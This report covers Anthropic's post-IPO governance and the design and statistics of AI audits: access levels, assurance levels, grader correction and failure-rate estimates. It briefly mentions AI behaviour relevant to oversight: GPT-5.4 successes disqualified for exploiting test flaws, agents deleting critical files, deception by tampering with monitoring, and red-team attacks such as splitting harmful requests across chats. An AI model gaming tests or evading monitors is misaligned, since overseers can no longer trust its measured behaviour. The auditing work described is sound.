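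Investors also had a check on the trust itself. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a safeguard, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. In a Harvard Law School paper covered by Fortune in June 2026, Fried and Reiter described this as a power to terminate the trust, but they still preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's.

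The offering also made contracts public. On 7 October loops complained that the trust agreement, a voting agreement and an investors' rights agreement were all secret. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its filing, including the trust agreement, an agreement among the founders and an investors' rights agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Securities law brought about this disclosure when Anthropic sought to raise money from the public, after years of outside criticism had failed to do so.

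Large parts of the commercial contracts remain blacked out. A company may withhold terms that it treats as confidential if they are not material, that is, not important to an investor's decision. Anthropic withheld its chip prices and the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding. Readers can see that Google's money depends on growth but not how much growth, so they can't judge whether delaying a release might lose Anthropic the money.

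Nasdaq's rules add little to what shareholders can enforce. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, so it does not have to have an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which receives advance notice of new trustees. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

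### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

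The duty makes the most difference when a choice would cost shareholders money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing so high a price, even if they had thought Musk a poor owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the effect on the public and refuse the offer.

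But the law permits that refusal more clearly than it requires it. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that read a risky model's test results and discussed them for an afternoon would probably meet that standard whether it released the model or held it back. Public benefit is also far harder to measure than profit, and the company must report on it to shareholders only every two years unless its charter requires more frequent reports.

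Only shareholders, not people harmed by the company, can enforce the duty. They must hold 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million of it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets*. The Delaware statute allows the $2 million route only at listed companies, so Anthropic's listing let smaller shareholders sue. At the $965 billion valuation of its May 2026 funding round, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, and several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach that amount. The threshold is based on ownership rather than votes, so a holder of Class N shares could sue too.

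Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. It might be more useful for forcing the company to disclose internal documents, such as a memo advising the board to delay a release. Shareholders can also sue on the opposite grounds, that the board gave too much weight to the public and too little to profit.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's contract

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After the reorganisation, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the shares in the business, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft has no right to elect one, even though its stake was slightly larger.

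Delaware's conditions are stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require changes, including halting a model's release. A public official can also enforce these conditions, whereas Anthropic's shareholders would have to pay for their own lawsuit.

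One weakness is that the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. If they approved a reckless release as directors of the business, they would have to act as foundation directors to remove themselves from the company's board. The conditions may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price.

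Microsoft's influence came from its contract. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, a milestone that affected some of Microsoft's rights. Shareholders could not cancel these terms by a vote, and the foundation could not cancel them by replacing the directors.

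OpenAI's listing was still only a possibility on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Until it lists, a shareholder must own the full 2 per cent of its stock to bring a balancing suit. That stake would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that EconoTimes gives as OpenAI's latest target.

### Suppliers that invest and lend

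Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the offering: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All of the shares were Class N, so any influence the buyers have over Anthropic must come from something other than these shares.

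Rijo describes the largest loan among the exhibits, in which Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and agrees to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes. They carry 9 per cent interest a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, with interest added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note grows to about $1.093 billion after a year at the lower rate and $1.136 billion at the higher one, so breaking the contract costs Anthropic about $43 million more a year for each $1 billion it borrows in that period.

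Other terms reward growth. Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, and AMD's funding depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. If Anthropic postponed a model for six months because of a dangerous flaw, it might earn less, miss a target and lose access to money just as its computing bills came due. That risk could weigh on the decision even if no supplier objected to the delay. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure, and the public record contains no example of a supplier doing so over safety.

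The offering reduced this dependence somewhat. Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares and AMD paid $2.5 billion. Both payments counted towards money they had earlier promised to invest if certain conditions were met. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion and cannot lose it by missing a target. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, and had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, so it will have to keep growing or raise money again.

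A smaller AI company has fewer options. If the forty-person company from the earlier example borrowed from its only cloud supplier and missed a payment, it could lose both the loan and the computers that run its product.

### Proposals and lawsuits at listed companies

Shareholders of a listed American company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting if they have held at least $2,000 of its stock for three years, or $25,000 for one year. Most proposals only ask the board to act, usually by publishing a report, and the board may decline even if a majority votes in favor.

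Shareholder proposals on AI have won substantial minority support. In February 2024, 37.5 per cent of votes at Apple supported requesting a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. In December 2024, during the 2025 proxy season, about 36 per cent at Microsoft supported requesting a report on how it obtains training data. Neither proposal passed, but a board has reason to notice when a third of votes go against its advice. Shareholders were voting on disclosure, which is a small burden for a company, and not on whether to delay a product.

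Big fund managers largely decide these results, because they vote the shares of millions of savers. Most have not been sympathetic to the proposals. In the 2024 season BlackRock supported about 4 per cent of environmental and social proposals of all kinds, and Vanguard supported none of those it considered in the United States. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has taken more interest, and in 2023 it asked companies to make their boards accountable for AI, explain how they use it and manage its risks. In November 2025 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said they would stop ruling on most of companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals during the coming season. That left companies freer to exclude proposals, and shareholders with little recourse except the courts.

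Outside investors cannot outvote a controlling founder, even when they all vote together. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, where shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. The activists had identified the problem well before it became so expensive, but they could not make Meta act through shareholder votes. Nobody can show, however, that a report to shareholders would have prevented the harm.

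Shareholders have a stronger claim over misleading statements than over bad decisions. After an IPO, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something it needed to include, without proving that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

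The SEC brought a case of this kind against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled the case in January 2025 without a fine. Two earlier cases, against investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI, ended in penalties totaling $400,000.

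These rules penalize a company for misrepresenting its safety, not for being unsafe. A developer that promises to test every model before release and secretly skips the tests may face a claim. If it discloses that it may skip them, an investor has little basis for one. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of Class A shares. A buyer who has read that will struggle to argue that they were misled if Anthropic later holds back a profitable model, so the warning makes caution legally safer.

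### Is weak shareholder power good for safety?

The case for limiting shareholders' power is that most buy shares to make money, while the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who own none. Directors who don't fear losing their seats can accept lower profits. Anthropic's filing gives some examples. The company has chosen not to build image and video generators, and it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Both decisions came before the listing, though, and the first also saved computing power for other work. ABC News quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps as saying the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

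The case against founder control is that founders make mistakes too, and outside investors are among the few people with both a reason to look for those mistakes and a legal right to information. Meta's settlement illustrates the risk. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns don't resolve the question, because a company can enrich its shareholders while harming others.

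Both sides can point to the founders' plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The Class F share lets them keep control afterwards. With less money at stake, they may find it easier to turn down a profitable but dangerous product. But they will also lose less if they judge a risk badly, and no outside shareholder can vote them out for it.

The stronger argument seems to be that shareholders were never likely to be a good check on catastrophic risk, because they tend to act when harm threatens the share price, which may be late. Removing their votes does little to reduce safety if someone else can stop the founders. At Anthropic, that depends on whether the trustees would replace directors over a safety dispute, which they have not yet had to do in public. A company protected from its shareholders also still faces pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is telling investors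 in the filing that it will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own, and that its business will fall behind if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

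## Choosing an audit's question, access and level of assurance

Investors, insurers and customers who want proof about an AI system often start with a question that no auditor can test, such as "Is this agent safe?" Before testing begins, whoever commissions the audit must turn that question into a precise claim, agree on what the auditor may see, and decide how much checking to pay for. These choices limit what the audit can show, however well the auditor does the work.

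### Turning a worry into a claim

Suppose a retailer worries that the forty-person company's customer-service agent will promise refunds that the retailer does not owe. The claim "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague for any evidence to disprove. A testable claim would be "In ordinary conversations with this retailer's customers, version 3.2 of the agent makes a wrong refund promise at most 5 times in 1,000." Shoppers who set out to trick the agent will probably get wrong promises more often, so a retailer worried about fraud needs a separate claim and different test conversations.

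How hard testers should push a system also depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing systems under identical conditions to compare them, but using the strongest credible set-up to find out what one system can do. In a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A poor score at 10 million tokens would therefore not have shown that the model would fail with more.

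The company's agent combines a rented model with written instructions, the retailer's refund policy, filters, and software that issues refunds. A change to any of these can change the error rate, so a version number may not be enough to identify the system. The auditor should record the exact version and settings of each part.

The parties should also fix the pass criterion before anyone sees results, including what counts as a failure. Is "you should get your money back" a promise? If they settle that afterwards, the company has a reason to argue for the lenient reading. Counting rules can matter a great deal. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then disqualified successes that exploited flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. (How many conversations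 an auditor needs is a statistical question, which the next section takes up.)

Finally, the parties need to agree on who may rely on the result. A report for the company's engineers can list weaknesses without reaching an overall conclusion. An insurer pricing a policy needs a conclusion, and may want a right to sue if the auditor was careless. Auditors often limit their responsibility to named readers, so a shopper who sees a certificate on a website may have no claim against the auditor.

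### What the auditor may see

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access. In the table below, weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and activations are the values it computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

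| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its choice | Run test questions and search for inputs that cause failures | Reveals few secrets, but the search can be slow and shows little about causes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Guide the search with those probabilities and estimate behaviour more precisely | Can reveal a model's size and design |
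| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further (fine-tuning) | Calculate stronger attacks, study internal representations and bring out dormant abilities | Greatest risk of theft, and requires specialists |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Trace a problem to its source, and find tests the developer skipped | Exposes trade secrets and known weaknesses, and takes up staff time |

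People use these labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and includes the model's written reasoning in black-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it is safer to list each permission.

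Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit, because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot generally rule them out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum, since it produces direct evidence about the system and works regardless of the system's internals. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, because the company may deploy different settings from those the auditor tested. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor can start with queries and ask for more access when the claim being audited requires it.

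To reduce the security risks of deeper access, developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run analyses through a controlled interface, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. They can also host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may leak more know-how than auditors do, because developers regularly recruit from one another. But Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor with several clients may unintentionally carry ideas between them.

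Deeper access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators have tested a version that is never released.

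### Matching access to the question

Black-box access is enough to measure how often the agent makes wrong refund promises, because each promise appears in the conversation. The auditor also needs some outside-the-box information, including the retailer's refund policy and the test customers' order records, to tell which promises are wrong. It needs a sample of real conversations too, since a test made up of simple questions would understate the agent's error rate. Access to the model's weights would help the company find out why the agent errs, but would do little to improve the measurement of how often it does.

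An auditor checking whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently could be asking either of two questions. One is whether the tool reacts to an applicant's name. The auditor can test this with only black-box access, by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The other question is whether the tool recommends men and women at similar rates. Suppose it penalises career breaks, and as a result recommends 40 of every 100 men who apply and 28 of every 100 women. It could pass the name test and still fail a criterion that the women's rate be at least 80 per cent of the men's, since 28 is only 70 per cent of 40. To calculate those rates, the auditor needs data on real applicants and must also know how the employer uses the tool's scores.

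White-box access can add evidence about the tool's reasoning. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy mainly needs outside-the-box access, because querying the model cannot show whether the safety team approved it before launch. If the policy requires a test for biological-weapons risks before each release, the auditor compares the dates of tests and releases, reads any exceptions that managers approved, and interviews the staff involved.

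*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a developer follows its own safety policy, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy is good enough to control the risk. A developer can pass a compliance review by following a weak policy. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had committed to commission compliance reviews.

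### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Two of its 48 authors are from AIUC, which would benefit from demand for audits. According to Fortune, AIUC also helps fund AVERI, the institute Brundage leads.

The plan covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
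- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files
- failures of information security, including theft of model weights
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

Auditors would verify what the company claims about each risk and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The plan includes models that the company uses only internally, since a dangerous model can cause harm without a public release. It excludes broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, as well as deployers and ordinary vendors. According to the plan, however, an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model it builds on.

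The plan's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What an outsider can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | The company may not follow its documents, or may have riskier systems |
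| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, incident history and staff interviews | In the areas sampled, practice matched policy, and the company deployed the model that the auditor tested | Problems outside the sample, or deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | The findings are very likely true of the whole company | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
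| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | The findings hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledged that such an engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor takes so much of what the company says on trust.

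An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, according to one estimate made with "very high uncertainty". The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those sums are trivial for the leading companies. Developers' reluctance to grant access and a shortage of qualified auditors look like larger obstacles than cost.

A high level of assurance means that the auditor is confident in its conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are very poor. Frontier AI also lacks widely accepted, detailed audit criteria, and existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without prescribing much of its content. Until better criteria exist, even an excellent audit may show only that a company has met modest commitments.

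### Internal and external audit

Many large companies have internal auditors, who examine how well the company controls its risks and report to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes them as the third of three lines of defence. Usually, the first line is the teams that build and sell the product, and the second is risk and compliance specialists. At a frontier developer, the safety team might test a model, and internal audit might check whether managers acted on the results.

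Internal auditors can see more than outsiders and can keep looking all year. They are well placed to notice that too many employees can copy a model's weights, or that managers keep approving exceptions to a release rule. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that audits of models go out of date fastest, while audits of governance stay useful longer. It cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so at least three would come out between annual audits. The paper suggests auditing different subjects at different intervals, and having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists where needed.

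The main weakness of internal audit is its lack of independence. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture it. If a founder controls the board, internal auditors may be reporting to the person whose decision they are criticising. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU code of practice requires companies to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but the assessors can be employees or outsiders. An investor or insurer has good reason to want an external audit as well as an internal one. The external auditor can save time by using the internal auditors' records, provided it repeats some of their checks.

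### What the audit contract should settle

The contract should state the claim, the system version, the permissions and the dates, and list anything the auditor will not examine. It should also let the auditor widen the inquiry after an unexpected finding. Under a rigid scope, an auditor who is testing refund promises and sees the agent reveal a shopper's address might have to leave that out of the report.

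An audit has to protect both the company's data and the auditor's. To protect its customers' conversations and its trade secrets, the company may give the auditor temporary accounts and log what the auditor opens. The auditor needs to protect its test questions, because a company that trains on them can raise its score without improving its product. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks, forbids developers to train on its evaluations and keeps some tasks entirely private. A much lower score on the private tasks than on the others suggests that the others have leaked.

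Freedom to publish is harder to secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside assessors. One clause requires OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-risk assessments have appeared after such reviews. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on models OpenAI has already released, though those findings come too late to affect the release.

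SecureBio's terms protect the evaluator better. Developers see a draft and can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Readers also need to know how the audit worked. The template in *Audit Cards* (2025) includes the auditor's identity and access, and the audit's scope and methods.

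Brundage and colleagues propose that a company disputing an audit's findings may correct factual errors and add evidence at set points. The auditor would record the company's objections and its replies to them, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

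Finally, the contract should list the events that trigger a retest. For the refund agent, these could include a new underlying model, a revised refund policy, permission to issue larger refunds, or a serious incident. The company should have to report these events to the auditor, who may not notice them otherwise, and the certificate should lapse if the company doesn't report them. The certificate should also have an expiry date, to cover changes that nobody thought to list.

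### How a true certificate can mislead

Suppose an auditor tests the agent's English text chats and finds 4 wrong refund promises per 1,000 conversations. The limit is 5, so the agent passes. But 30 per cent of its conversations are in Spanish, where it makes 40 wrong promises per 1,000. Across all conversations the rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 40, or 14.8 per 1,000, almost three times the limit. The certificate is accurate about English chats, but a retailer that sees only "certified for refund accuracy" will wrongly conclude that the agent meets the limit across all its conversations.

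Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it described the whole. A frontier developer could have its flagship chatbot audited while its engineers use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The developer could also pass an audit with one set of filters and later relax them. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still help an attacker who splits the work across several chats. A company can defend its public interface well while leaving its weights exposed to a thief, who could then run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

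Auditing the whole company would reduce these errors, but few customers can pay for that or persuade a frontier developer to agree. A cheaper remedy is to print the audit's limits next to the result. The refund certificate could read "English text chats only, 70 per cent of conversations in May, version 3.2". A retailer with many Spanish-speaking customers would then know to ask for another test before signing.

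## Testing an AI system through its inputs and outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access and enough well-chosen inputs can estimate how often a system fails under the conditions tested, but needs a different kind of test to find out how badly it can fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) distinguishes four kinds of test. The table shows how each applies to the forty-person company's customer-service agent.

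| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does this system compare with others? | Put the same 500 standard support questions to five vendors' agents |
| Performance evaluation | How often does it fail at its own job? | Run thousands of conversations like those the retailer's shoppers have |
| Red teaming | How badly can someone make it fail? | Try to trick the agent into revealing another shopper's address |
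| Fault injection, or chaos testing | What happens when something around it breaks? | Make the order database return a blank record, and see whether the agent invents an order or calls a person |

Auditors have few settled practices to follow. In early 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in a request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming or evaluations of agents. In August NIST published another draft to help organisations build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An auditor testing an agent therefore still has to make and explain many choices.

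### Drawing test conversations from real use

The best starting point is a random sample of the agent's recent conversations, with personal details removed. A person or another AI model can then play the shopper, using the facts and aims of a real case. Replaying the shopper's original messages wouldn't work, because the shopper would have written something else if the agent had replied differently. Simulated shoppers may be clearer and more patient than real ones, which would make the agent seem to perform better than it does.

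Public test sets are a poor substitute for such a sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The gap is partly by design, since the prompts are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Nobody knows how closely they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. A clean result on one kind of input therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate for another kind.

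An auditor may test risky conversations more heavily, but must then correct for this when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose 90 per cent of the agent's conversations are about deliveries and 10 per cent are about refunds. The auditor tests 5,000 of each and finds 1 failure among the deliveries and 10 among the refunds. Adding these up gives 11 failures in 10,000. Weighting each rate by its share of real traffic gives 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.002, or 3.8 per 10,000. The auditor learns more about where the failures are by testing refunds more heavily, but the unweighted total would overstate the overall rate almost threefold.

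### Running each test more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If an agent mishandles a certain request one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, while ten runs will miss it only 11 per cent of the time.

Repeating a scenario gives an auditor more information about it, but less about the system overall than new scenarios would. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 10 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so an estimate from 20,000 conversations is about as precise as one from 10,500 independent conversations.

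Reports should therefore state what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that 4 prompts had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts might produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

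A simple average also hides useful information when test items differ a lot in difficulty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses models that estimate each item's difficulty and split the variation in scores among its sources. An auditor could use these models to see whether adding scenarios or rerunning the same ones would do more to reduce the uncertainty in a result.

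### Correcting an imperfect grader

Reading 20,000 conversations takes people a long time, so auditors often have another AI model grade them. The grader misses some real failures and flags some acceptable conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations it passes. To estimate both, people label a sample of conversations by hand and compare their labels with the grader's.

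Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers have used since the 1970s to adjust for faulty diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 5 per cent of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.88, which is 3.4 per cent. As a check, about 341 of every 10,000 conversations would be real failures, and the grader would catch 307 of them. It would also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the other 9,659, or 193, for a total of 500 flags, which is 5 per cent of the 10,000.

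The corrected rate is uncertain because the auditor has only estimated the grader's accuracy. If people labelled 100 failures and 500 acceptable conversations, and the grader then marked 10,000 conversations, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95 per cent interval of about 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Having the grader mark more conversations would barely narrow this interval. If people labelled 5,000 acceptable conversations instead of 500, it would narrow to about 2.8 to 4.2 per cent.

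When a grader is weak, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is close to zero. The correction divides by this figure, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found that a grader's accuracy can depend on whose work it is grading. On biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.38 on this figure for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for another's. When Fiedler reused one model's calibration for the other, a comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. An auditor who retests an agent after it switches to a new underlying model should therefore recheck the grader too.

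The correction is nearly useless for rare failures. If an agent fails badly in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, 20,000 conversations would contain about 6 real failures and, at a specificity of 98 per cent, produce about 400 false alarms. If the true specificity were 98.1 per cent, there would be 20 fewer false alarms, which is more than three times the number of real failures.

Having people read every flagged conversation is a practical way to remove the false alarms, but it doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses one failure in ten, 6 confirmed failures mean there were probably 6 or 7 in total. Checking 1,000 unflagged conversations by hand wouldn't settle how many it missed, because even if the check found none, there could still be nearly 60 among the rest. The auditor can learn more by planting known failures of various kinds among the conversations and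 counting how many the grader catches.

### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no costly failures, meaning errors for which the retailer would demand compensation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent. An auditor who used this method on many systems would set the limit too low at most about one time in 20. If the agent handles two million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 2,000 costly failures.

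The rule of three is a useful shortcut that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures. Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and applies it to existing AI test sets. If a system has no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The table shows Kaur's figures for the chance that a system with a given true failure rate completes a test with no failures.

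| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Thus, if a system shows no failures on a few hundred prompts, that is almost no evidence against a rare failure, though it is good evidence against a common one. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. For harms that might occur once in 100,000 uses but kill people, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

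Now suppose the auditor runs 20,000 independent conversations with the customer-service agent, and human reviewers confirm 6 costly failures. The estimated rate is 3 per 10,000, with an exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 6.5 per 10,000. At two million conversations a year, the best estimate is 600 costly failures annually, but anything from about 220 to 1,300 is consistent with the test. An insurer can use this rate to set a premium if it accounts for the whole range.

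That interval assumes the 20,000 conversations were independent. If they were instead 2,000 scenarios run ten times each, and all 6 failures came from one scenario, the auditor has found only one faulty scenario in 2,000. The interval for the share of faulty scenarios is much wider, from about 0.1 to 28 per 10,000. The company would have only one known bug to fix, but the auditor would know much less about how many others remain.

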